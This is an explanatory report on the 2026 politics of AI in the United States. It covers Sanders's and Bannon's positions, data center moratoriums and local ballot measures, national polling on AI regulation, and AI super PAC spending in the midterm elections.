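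The bill lets a president remove members of the commission only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. But Sanders complained in a 2025 report that Trump had illegally fired a member of the independent labor board. If a president similarly ignored the limits on removing commission members, that president would gain influence over every major AI company through the commission.

Sanders has some support within the industry for the basic idea. The bill quotes OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund and Anthropic's suggestion of national funds with stakes in AI. It also quotes a passage in which Musk proposed government checks but not a fund. None of the three is quoted as endorsing the transfer of half of a company without payment. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under Republican control, and Congress had not passed it by early December.

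### Bannon on bailouts and profits

At the assembly, Bannon complained about losses as well as profits, and his worry about bailouts had some basis. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could provide a "backstop" for the company's borrowing. She withdrew the remark the same day, and Altman said OpenAI did not want government guarantees.

A simple example shows why a bailout matters. Suppose a company is equally likely to gain or lose $100 billion, and the government covers the whole loss in a bailout. The table gives the average result in billions of dollars.

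| | No bailout | Bailout |
|---|---|---|
| Private owners hold everything | Owners 0, public 0 | Owners +50, public −50 |
| Public holds half | Owners 0, public 0 | Owners +25, public −25 |

Refusing to bail out AI companies would remove the unfairness Bannon described, while public ownership would only halve it. Sanders's bill forbids the fund to rescue a failing AI company, but Congress could still use other money, and might be more tempted to do so if every voter received a payment from the industry. Sanders's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The Treasury would lose no money because it would have paid nothing for the shares, but the public would bear half of any fall in the companies' value.

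Bannon offers no remedy in the remarks Shepard and Birnbaum quote. The closest he has come is endorsing the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which includes principles on bailouts and liability. Liability matters because the public can end up paying even without a bailout. If an AI system did more damage than its maker could pay for, the victims would bear the remaining costs.

### The Trump administration and public stakes

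The administration ruled out bailouts for AI companies in November 2025, when David Sacks responded to Friar's remark, but it has been more willing to own shares. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan an American sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cited in support of his own proposed fund. That August the government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for roughly $9 billion, most of it in grants Congress had already funded. Sanders, who had proposed something similar in 2022, welcomed the deal. By June 2026 Trump had also expressed interest in giving the public a stake in AI.

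The Intel deal differs from Sanders's plan in that Intel consented and received money, and the government took no board seat and promised to vote with the company's directors on most matters. A similar stake in AI companies would give the public part of the profits, which Bannon accuses the companies of keeping for themselves. It would not give the public the power over AI development that Sanders wants, and taxpayers would lose money if the shares fell below the price the government paid.

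## Data centers: moratoriums, ballot measures and protest

By 2026, many Americans had heard that a company wanted to build a data center near them. Sanders proposed a national moratorium on new data centers. On the right, Bannon's ally Amy Kremer organized protests and a 35-stop bus tour, but her group, Humans First, opposed a national moratorium and wanted each community to decide. On November 3, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests. Those votes blocked or hindered particular projects, but there is little evidence that they slowed AI development.

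### What the neighbors pay and what they get

A data center is a building that houses computers for storing, processing and sending data, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. Data centers built for AI hold thousands of specialized chips that run day and night. A 20-megawatt site uses about as much electricity as 16,000 average American homes, and the largest sites use more than 50 times that.

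Cooling the chips can take a lot of water, and fans and backup generators make noise. Some sites also burn gas to make their own power. In Memphis, residents fought Musk's xAI over pollution from its turbines, and the civil rights group NAACP sued, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). People also resent the secrecy. Companies often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents may not learn of a project until it is nearly settled.

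Electricity bills are the most common complaint and the hardest to assess. Indiana households paid 17.5 percent more for utilities in 2025 than in 2024, according to a Citizens Action Coalition analysis cited by Fortune (2025). The coalition campaigns against data centers, and its figure does not separate the data centers' effect from fuel costs or grid repairs.

A better estimate comes from PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. Its independent market monitor calculated in 2025 that existing and expected data centers had added $9.3 billion to the cost of one such auction, which came to $14.7 billion in all. The extra cost per person was therefore

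$9.3 billion ÷ 67 million ≈ $139 for the year

Businesses pay part of this, so the average household's bill rose by less than the figure implies. Part of the demand came from data centers that had not yet been built.

New customers can also make electricity cheaper. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that states with faster growth in demand tended to have smaller price increases over the previous five years, or even decreases after inflation. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data center buys another 2 billion and the utility needs no new equipment, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility has to spend another $400 million a year on plants and power lines, that cost rises to 11.7 cents. Whether other customers pay more depends on how much spare capacity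 the grid has and whether regulators charge the data center for the equipment it needs.

The industry replies that data centers bring jobs and tax revenue. The investor Gavin Baker made this case in a post that Nvidia's chief executive helped spread, according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026). He pointed to the demand for electricians, plumbers and welders, and argued that local property taxes could outweigh the sales tax exemptions that many states offer. He also thought new projects should have to use closed-loop cooling, which recycles water. Building trades unions support many of the projects for the jobs, according to PBS News.

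Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and its legislature's audit commission supported part of this argument in 2024. In five counties and cities with established data centers, the industry supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue. But most of the jobs came from construction. The commission found that a typical large building employed about 1,500 people at the height of construction and about 50 once it was running.

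The tax argument also combines county and state budgets. The county collects the property tax, while the state gives up most of the sales tax. In Texas, the sales tax exemption will cost a projected $3.3 billion, according to research by the watchdog group Good Jobs First cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). A data center can therefore be a good deal for its host town but a bad one for the rest of the state.

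### Sanders's national moratorium

Sanders began calling for a national moratorium in December 2025. On March 25, 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats.

The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have either very dense server racks or liquid cooling. Companies could not start or continue building such a site or upgrade an existing one, but data centers already running could stay open. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each site's water, energy, noise, pollution, jobs and wages.

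The moratorium has no end date. According to the text of Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, it would last until Congress passed laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release
- workers share the economic gains, with policies to prevent job losses caused by AI
- new data centers do not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment
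- affected communities can approve or reject them
- they receive no government subsidies and create union jobs

One of those laws would also have to state that the moratorium was over. Some of the conditions are nearly impossible to meet if "ensure" has its ordinary meaning, since no law can guarantee that a large new user of electricity will never raise anyone's bill. A later Congress could ignore the list and repeal the moratorium, but it would need the president's signature and usually 60 votes in the Senate. In 2026 the companies could keep building while Congress was deadlocked. The bill's main effect would be to make them wait until Congress acted.

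Other supporters of a halt have asked for a less open-ended one. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls for a "time-bound" national moratorium in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. In a June letter organized by Food & Water Watch, more than 520 organizations, including Greenpeace, asked Congress to halt large new data centers.

Republicans, and Democrats who feared losing ground to China, gave the bill little support. Democratic support for a moratorium grew during the year. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium before the end of July. On November 17, two weeks after the elections, leading and incoming House Democrats did the same, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Congress had not passed the bill by early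 December, but Democrats will control both chambers in January 2027, so a moratorium has a better chance of a House vote than it had in March, though Trump could still veto it.

### Bannon, Kremer and Humans First

Bannon has publicized the opposition to data centers more than he has proposed a program. He devoted part of his April 10 show to stopping projects in central Florida, and Kremer took part, according to a transcript of War Room's *Episode 5289* (2026). According to The Jerusalem Post, he and Sanders both worry about power and water use, lost jobs and surveillance, and both distrust the technology companies. Sanders told an interviewer that "many of the right-wing people have the same concerns that I have".

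The demands on Bannon's side are easier to find in the work of Humans First. Its chair, Kremer, helped start the Tea Party in 2009 and compares the anger at data centers to the anger of that time. She also represents Georgia on the Republican National Committee (Talcott, 2026, *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*). Her seat there makes her campaign awkward for the party, because Trump supports the building boom and has written that its opponents want to be "backwards and poor".

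On July 18, Humans First coordinated 142 protests in 42 states. Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026) called this the first nationwide effort of its kind. Some of the protests were tiny. A critic from the Lexington Institute, a think tank, counted 12 to 15 people in Charles Town, West Virginia, most of them elderly. One wore a T-shirt for a Democratic candidate, and the critic concluded that there was no evidence the group was conservative. That conclusion is hard to accept given Kremer's career. The T-shirt is better evidence that her protests attracted people who did not share her politics.

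Renee Spaziani helped organize a protest in central New Jersey after seeing an advertisement on Facebook. She had not known that Kremer helped organize the January 6 rally, and she told Transformer that she was focused on opposing the data center. People like her make it easy to assemble a left-right crowd, because they can oppose the same data center without agreeing about Trump or even about AI.

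The bus tour began in August and went through several states with close elections. Kremer argued that technology companies were passing the cost of their infrastructure on to local people (Parks, 2026, *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'*). The bus stopped in Lincoln, Illinois, in September. In Brigham City, Utah, the group posed with a cardboard cutout of Kevin O'Leary, the investor behind a large project in the county, and called for public involvement in planning (KSL).

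In a June 2026 preview version of its website, *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, Humans First calls itself "pro-innovation" and rejects outright the national moratorium that Sanders wants. The group asks for openness, a fair deal and each community's right to protect itself. Under this approach, a town that wanted a data center could have one, while Sanders's bill would forbid it until Congress lifted the ban.

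The two camps overlap on local consent, which is one of Sanders's conditions for ending his moratorium. A bill that banned secret agreements and gave towns a vote could plausibly attract both. Some Republicans would go further, including Representative Nancy Mace, who has supported a moratorium in her state, South Carolina.

Sanders and Humans First also differ on whether limits on data centers should slow AI itself. Sanders's office announced the bill as a way to slow AI development and "give democracy a chance to catch up". The Humans First page links data centers to the AI they run, but it lists existential risk last among seven dangers of AI. Bannon also wants to slow AI, but at the assembly he wanted the president to do it.

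### Whether fewer data centers would mean less AI

Many protesters share Sanders's reasoning. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks the opposition, told Fortune (2026) that some people now oppose data centers that are nowhere near their homes. In his view, "what they oppose is AI", and they think blocking the data centers will stop it.

Local opposition has disrupted construction. Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, that developers delayed or canceled in the first three months of 2026. But a delayed project may still open, and a developer who cancels in one county may build in the next. When a project met resistance in Memphis, the developer moved it across the state line, according to the AI Now Institute. Brookings expected moratoriums to calm local resistance for a time without slowing the national boom.

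The effect of a local halt on computing power depends on whether AI companies are short of chips or of places to run them. Blocking a site only changes where the chips go if companies have more approved sites than chips, but it delays new capacity if chips are waiting for buildings and electricity. Suppose developers plan 10 gigawatts of new capacity in a year and towns block 2 gigawatts of it. If three quarters of the blocked capacity is built elsewhere a year later, AI companies get 20 percent less new capacity in the first year but permanently lose only 5 percent of what was planned.

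A size limit can also miss much AI development. A four-megawatt site full of Nvidia H100 chips could reach the computing threshold in Sanders's superintelligence bill in about 100 days, so a 20-megawatt site could reach it in about 20. His data center bill would probably still cover such a site because of the phrase "at scale", but a state rule based only on megawatts would not.

A national halt is harder to avoid, but companies could build abroad. In a hypothetical example, the United States and the rest of the world each start with 50 units of computing capacity, and each would normally add 50 in a year.

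| After one year | United States | Elsewhere | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| US halt, and all the diverted chips find a home abroad | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| US halt, and half of them do | 50 | 125 | 175 |
| US halt with a chip export ban, and other suppliers add 10 | 50 | 60 | 110 |

Without limits on exports, an American halt might barely reduce the world's total data center capacity, and American companies could rent the new foreign capacity to train their models. More of the work would also move to places where US officials cannot inspect it. The halt would still have some effect because foreign sites also need power and permits, which take time to get.

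Sanders's bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. No country appears to have a full set of such laws, so the ban would cover Britain and Japan as well as China. That is broader than Bannon's demand for "no chips" for China, although Bannon usually talks more about cutting countries off.

The export ban makes the bill a much more serious attempt to slow AI than a construction halt alone, but it also makes the bill harder to pass and enforce. Taiwan manufactures most advanced AI chips, so the Commerce Department would have to apply the ban to chips that never enter the United States. China, which makes its own chips, would be among the countries best able to keep building. Laboratories could also keep training better models on the computers they already have. Sanders's September bill is a more direct measure against superintelligence because it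 would limit training itself.

### Maine and New York

Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium. In April 2026 its legislature passed L.D. 307, sponsored by Melanie Sachs, a Democrat from Freeport. The bill would have stopped state and local permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 1, 2027, while a 13-member council studied where such sites should go.

Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the moratorium bill over a $550 million data center planned for the town of Jay. The town had spent two years working on the project to replace a paper mill that had provided 22 percent of its tax base before closing in 2023. Mills wrote in her veto letter that she expected the data center to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones (Maine Governor's Office, 2026). At 100 permanent jobs, the investment is $5.5 million per job. She wrote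 that a moratorium was appropriate and that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay.

The House had first passed the bill 79 to 62. On April 29 it voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, but the override failed because it needed 92 votes, according to the official roll call. The Jay project could therefore go ahead. But Mills had also signed a law that barred data centers from the state's business tax incentives.

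New York acted next, on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order pausing certain state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. The law firm Foley (2026) described it as the first statewide moratorium of its kind. Another firm, DWT, warned in *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) against reading it as a blanket ban.

| | Sanders's bill | Maine, L.D. 307 | New York's order |
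|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Over 20 megawatts with dense racks or liquid cooling; none for sites running AI at scale | 20 megawatts or more | 50 megawatts or more |
| What stops | Construction and upgrades | State and local permits | Some state environmental permits |
| Main exceptions | None | None | Sites mainly for manufacturing, medical care or education |
| End | When Congress passes the required laws and lifts it | November 1, 2027 | When the state finishes an environmental study, expected to take about a year |
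| Result by December 2026 | Not passed | Vetoed | In force since July |

Both state measures focused on data centers' use of electricity, water and land. Neither tied the end of the pause to the safety of AI models, so a company could meet every condition and then use the site to train an AI system, however powerful.

### The votes of November 3

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local data center measures, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC described all 41 as restrictions, but a list from the election reference site Ballotpedia shows that 13 of them would have helped data centers or expressed support for them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters rejected all 13 and approved 27 measures on the other side.

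| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Passed |
| Partial ban | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Failed |
| Rezoning or other approval to help a project | 6 | Failed |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Failed |

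The industry's only win was in Harwood, where voters rejected a requirement to review certain developments, including data centers. They were not voting on whether to invite a company to build one. All three six-month moratoriums were passed by towns in Maine, where a statewide moratorium had failed in April.

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) overstated the results of the ballot measures by reporting that voters outside Harwood had either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. Nine of the measures had no legal force, and others only added a condition. In Perry, Ohio, for instance, developers of very large data centers must now give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks.

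Mahoney also reported that 77 percent of voters had rejected data center development, many of them in votes on a specific site. The figure does not represent national opinion, because 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio and more than half began as citizens' petitions, which people start where opposition is already strong. Towns where residents welcomed a data center, or had not heard of one coming, mostly held no vote.

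The results are even weaker evidence of voters' views on AI. No one on November 3 voted on pausing AI training or banning superintelligence. Voters may oppose a data center because of its noise or accept one for its tax revenue, whatever they think of AI. The measure in Grove City, Ohio, requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, so it would also apply to a large enough factory.

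Some voters surely wanted to stop AI, as Vila's account of the opposition suggests, but the returns don't show how many did and how many were worried about their electricity bills. If the companies start paying for their own power lines and recycling their water, people who object to the bills might change their votes, while those who object to AI would have no reason to. Three more local votes on whether to prohibit data centers were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

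## What polls and the 2026 elections show about AI as a cross-party issue

The local votes were about data centers, but national pollsters asked about AI itself. In 2026 they found that large majorities of Democrats and about half of Republicans, sometimes more, wanted AI slowed down or regulated more tightly. It is much less clear that AI changed many votes. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in close races lost in November, but Republicans lost in many places that night as Democrats won control of Congress.

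### Five polls from 2026

In its *AI Topline* (2026) survey, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked directly whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. The polling firm SSRS conducted the survey, mostly online, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* (2026).

The progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked about Sanders and Casar's superintelligence bill within a week of its announcement, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll by AP-NORC, a research center that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's NORC. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll for The Economist. Fox News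 (2026) hired a Democratic and a Republican firm to run its poll together.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17 to March 20; 1,330 adult citizens | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 72% | 53% |
| Fox News | May 15 to 18; 1,002 registered voters | The US should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation | About 60% | 50% | About 40% |
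| Data for Progress, from Common Dreams | Early September; more than 1,300 likely voters | Support a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 72% | 70% | 63% |
| YouGov | September 18 to 21; US adults | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, from Labow | September 24 to 28; 2,140 adults | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | – | 54% |

The Republican figures of 53 and 54 percent are so close to half that sampling error matters. Annenberg's margin of error was 3.5 points for the whole sample and would be between five and six points for its 519 Republicans, so "about half of Republicans" is a safer description than "a majority".

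But only 7 percent of Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too much to regulate AI, while 39 percent thought it had done about the right amount. Even among the 84 people in the sample who felt very positive about AI, 43 percent thought the government had done too little.

### How the question changes the answer

In a March survey of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, 57 percent said AI was moving too fast and only 2 percent said too slowly. Respondents were nearly evenly split about its future development, with 44 percent optimistic and 41 percent pessimistic. Someone campaigning for a pause could quote the first result and an industry lobbyist the second, but the two are compatible, since a person can look forward to new medicines and still want more time for safety checks.

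The 68 percent overall support that Data for Progress found for Sanders's bill is harder to interpret. The question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the result can't show how many people wanted only one of them. Calling the pause temporary probably also raised support. Later that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A pause on advanced AI is a temporary stop, so some of the same voters might support it when it is called a pause and reject it when it is called a stop. On the ban alone, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a study in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

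The gap between the parties also depends on the question. Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were 22 points apart on the pace of AI. But about eight in ten adults, including similar shares of both parties, wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. This is easy to agree with, because few people want AI to escape human control and the question included no trade-offs.

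Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports an April poll that asked voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping America's lead over China. A majority chose the rules. Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats, but more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it. This is better evidence of cross-party support than the question about human control, because it presented voters with the main argument that Trump and Speaker Johnson make against restrictions.

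### Where the two parties' voters divide

Democratic and Republican voters disagree about foreign policy on AI much as Sanders and Bannon do. In a Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats said the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while six in ten Republicans said it should act independently. Coordination could mean working with Britain or Japan, so Republicans might like a treaty with China even less.

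The parties seem to be moving apart on AI more generally. In June 2025, Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI's growing use. In May 2026, The Washington Times (2026) reported on an Axios Harris poll in which 44 percent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats. The pollsters asked different questions, so the two results can't establish a trend, but the party gaps in September's polls also suggest that the parties are diverging. Republicans may be warming to AI because a Republican president promotes it.

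Support for AI rules does not always come with trust in the government that would write them. In a Pew survey from February 2026, 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, according to The Next Web (2026). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reported that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans. This is awkward for Sanders because his bill would create a department that Trump would staff.

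### Agreement and strength of feeling

Bannon told Semafor in the spring that for populist conservatives AI was "right next to immigration, our top issue". He was describing his own part of the Republican Party and cited no poll. To test the claim, a pollster would have to ask people which issue will decide their vote, or have them rank AI against immigration, prices and health care. The AP-NORC question about human control asked only what should matter in the government's approach to AI, so someone who never thinks about AI when voting could still answer "extremely important".

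The difference matters because a large majority with weak feelings can lose to a small minority with strong ones. Among 1,000 voters split as Data for Progress found, 680 would support Sanders's bill and 250 would oppose it. If 3 percent of the supporters and 12 percent of the opponents changed their vote over the bill (both percentages are invented), a politician who backed it would gain about 20 votes and lose 30.

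Neither party had a clear advantage on AI in the AP-NORC poll. Twenty-three percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent thought neither party could do a good job. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The political scientist Matt Levendusky said that either party could benefit if it convinced the public that it had the right approach (Miami Herald, 2026).

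Opposition to local data centers rose while broader views of AI stayed about the same. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reported that 61 percent of respondents opposed new data centers nearby, up 12 points from the February and March survey. A candidate could therefore gain from attacking a local project without gaining from a promise to ban superintelligence.

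### Whether an endorsement moves supporters

Bannon is useful to the alliance mainly if Trump's supporters listen to him on AI even when Trump disagrees. The party splits in ordinary polls can't show whether they do, because a Republican who wants AI slowed down may have wanted that before hearing Bannon. A pollster could test this by describing the same proposal to three randomly chosen groups, telling one that Bannon supports it, telling another that Sanders does, and giving the third no name. If the groups were large enough, any sizable difference in their answers would come from the endorsement.

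Political scientists have run experiments like this on issues other than AI. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope randomly told some people that Trump supported a liberal policy, told others that he supported a conservative one, and did not mention him to the rest. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow Trump in either direction. The result suggests that Trump could move many Republicans on AI, but it is much weaker evidence about the influence of a podcaster who disagrees with him.

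Trump called fears of AI a hoax on September 14, and *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, began the next day. Asked what they prioritized most in AI, 73 percent of Republicans chose safety and 18 percent chose innovation. Among Republicans, 77 percent approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy, and another 42 percent weren't sure about it.

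Not all Republicans had adopted Trump's view within two days, but he may have persuaded some. Only a panel study, which interviews the same people before and after an event, could show how many.

### The super PACs and Sanders's demand

Two networks provided most of the AI money in the 2026 elections. One of them, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). By April 2026 the network had raised more than $140 million, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026).

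Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei personally gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit in the network on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

At the assembly, Sanders demanded that AI chief executives stop funding super PACs that oppose supporters of strict AI rules. This applies much more to Leading the Future than to Public First, which usually spends to help such candidates. But the chief executives could not have met the demand by themselves, because much of Leading the Future's money came from investors and from Brockman.

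In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working, but he did not promise to stop. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left afterward, according to Stan.

### The New York primary

By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores. Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in a safely Democratic district in New York City. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Three other AI-focused groups spent nearly $19 million supporting him, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). He finished a close second to Micah Lasher in the June primary.

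Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but the result is hard to call a defeat for AI regulation because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Money alone doesn't explain the result, because the AI groups supporting Bores spent more than twice as much as the one opposing him. The attacks may have hurt him, or they may have helped him by making a little-known assemblyman famous.

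Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that this was the only race so far in which both sides of the AI industry had fought each other. Elsewhere, the industry's money often paid for messages about other subjects. In the Illinois primaries in March, AI and cryptocurrency groups often lost, and their advertisements only occasionally mentioned their industries, according to Fortune (2026).

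### The results in November

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to a count by the writer Molly White that Stan cited. Larger figures usually include spending by the cryptocurrency industry. The $250 million in the headline *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) is mostly crypto money, including $64 million spent on a single Senate race in Ohio.

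The table below uses White's figures for races with AI money, except for the higher of the two South Carolina sums, which comes from Stan. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group outside the two main networks, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger rules.

| Race | AI money | Purpose | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million or $4.8 million | For Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
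| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | For Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | For Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | For Ashley Hinson (R) | Josh Turek (D) |
| Kansas Senate | AI groups, $81,000 | For Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000, in the primary | For Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |
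| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First, $960,000, in the primary | For Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000, in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | For Laurie Buckhout (R); against her | Don Davis (D) |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First, $600,000 | Against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |

The candidates' party predicts these results better than the source of the money does. Democrats won eight of the nine races, and in the ninth, Ricketts beat an independent. Public First, which wants more regulation, backed a Republican who lost in Alabama and opposed one who lost in Colorado.

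In a Senate race in Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future spent $81,000 on an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that politicians like Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". The Republican it supported lost, but the advertisement probably had little to do with the loss, since $81,000 is a small sum in a Senate race.

### Why a win or a loss does not measure the money's effect

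Super PACs can look much more powerful than they are because they choose which races to enter. At one point in the primaries, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won and one had lost, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. But many were likely to win anyway. Fox News reported that the network planned to spend $1.5 million on three candidates in reliably Republican districts, two of whom Trump had already endorsed. If a committee backs 20 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning, it can expect 19 victories even if its money has no effect.

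*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same "back the winners" strategy in cryptocurrency, where the main network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

Losses can also mislead, by making spending look less effective than it was. Committees spend the most on a close race when their candidate is in trouble, so a candidate who would have lost by six points might lose by four with their help, and the result would still count as a failure. Money may matter more in primaries, where voters can't rely on a party label. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm paid for nearly half of the advertising that supported Chris Gober in a crowded primary, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and he won the nomination.

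The national swing toward Democrats makes it especially hard to tell how much AI affected November's results. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats in important races. That anger may well have helped in South Carolina, where Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline." Voters elsewhere rejected data centers in local ballots the same day. But big spenders with no particular stake in AI policy also lost. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) lists the businessmen Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson, who lost their own races.

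A fairer test would compare Graham with similar Republicans who had no AI money and faced no campaign about data centers. If Republicans in comparable states did eight points worse than in the previous election and she did too, neither the money nor the issue made a visible difference. If she did 12 points worse, AI could be part of the reason, although her weakness as a candidate or a strong opponent could produce the same gap.

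An experiment would be better still. In 2006, political scientists worked with Governor Rick Perry's campaign in Texas to randomize where and when about $2 million of his early advertisements ran. The advertisements raised his support substantially, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week. An AI super PAC could run a similar test, though it would have little reason to publish a disappointing result.

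The elections show that a Republican can defy the White House on AI and still win. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to, and he attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate. He won in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

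## Commentators on AI populism and the left-right alliance

Doug Fiefia's attacks on AI super PACs in Utah are an example of what some commentators call AI populism, politics that sets ordinary people against a wealthy elite accused of controlling AI and taking its profits. After the assembly, writers disagreed about whether to welcome AI populism. Robert Reich hoped that anger at the AI companies would turn voters' attention to the people he thinks deserve it. Joseph Kishore thought Sanders was lending respectability to Bannon, whom he considered a fascist. Others doubted that Sanders and Bannon could achieve much together because they agreed on so little. Libertarians and investors worried about what such politics might lead to.

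### What populism means

The political scientist Cas Mudde gave the most widely used definition of populism in his 2004 article *The Populist Zeitgeist*. In his account, populists divide society into a pure people and a corrupt elite, and want politics to carry out the people's general will. Mudde called populism a "thin" ideology because it leaves most policy questions open, so populists have to take the rest of their positions from elsewhere, usually socialism or nationalism. This helps explain how Sanders and Bannon could describe the AI industry in such similar words but make such different demands.

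In *The Populist Explosion* (2016), the journalist John Judis distinguished left-wing populists, who set the people against an elite, from right-wing populists, who also accuse the elite of favoring a third group, such as immigrants.

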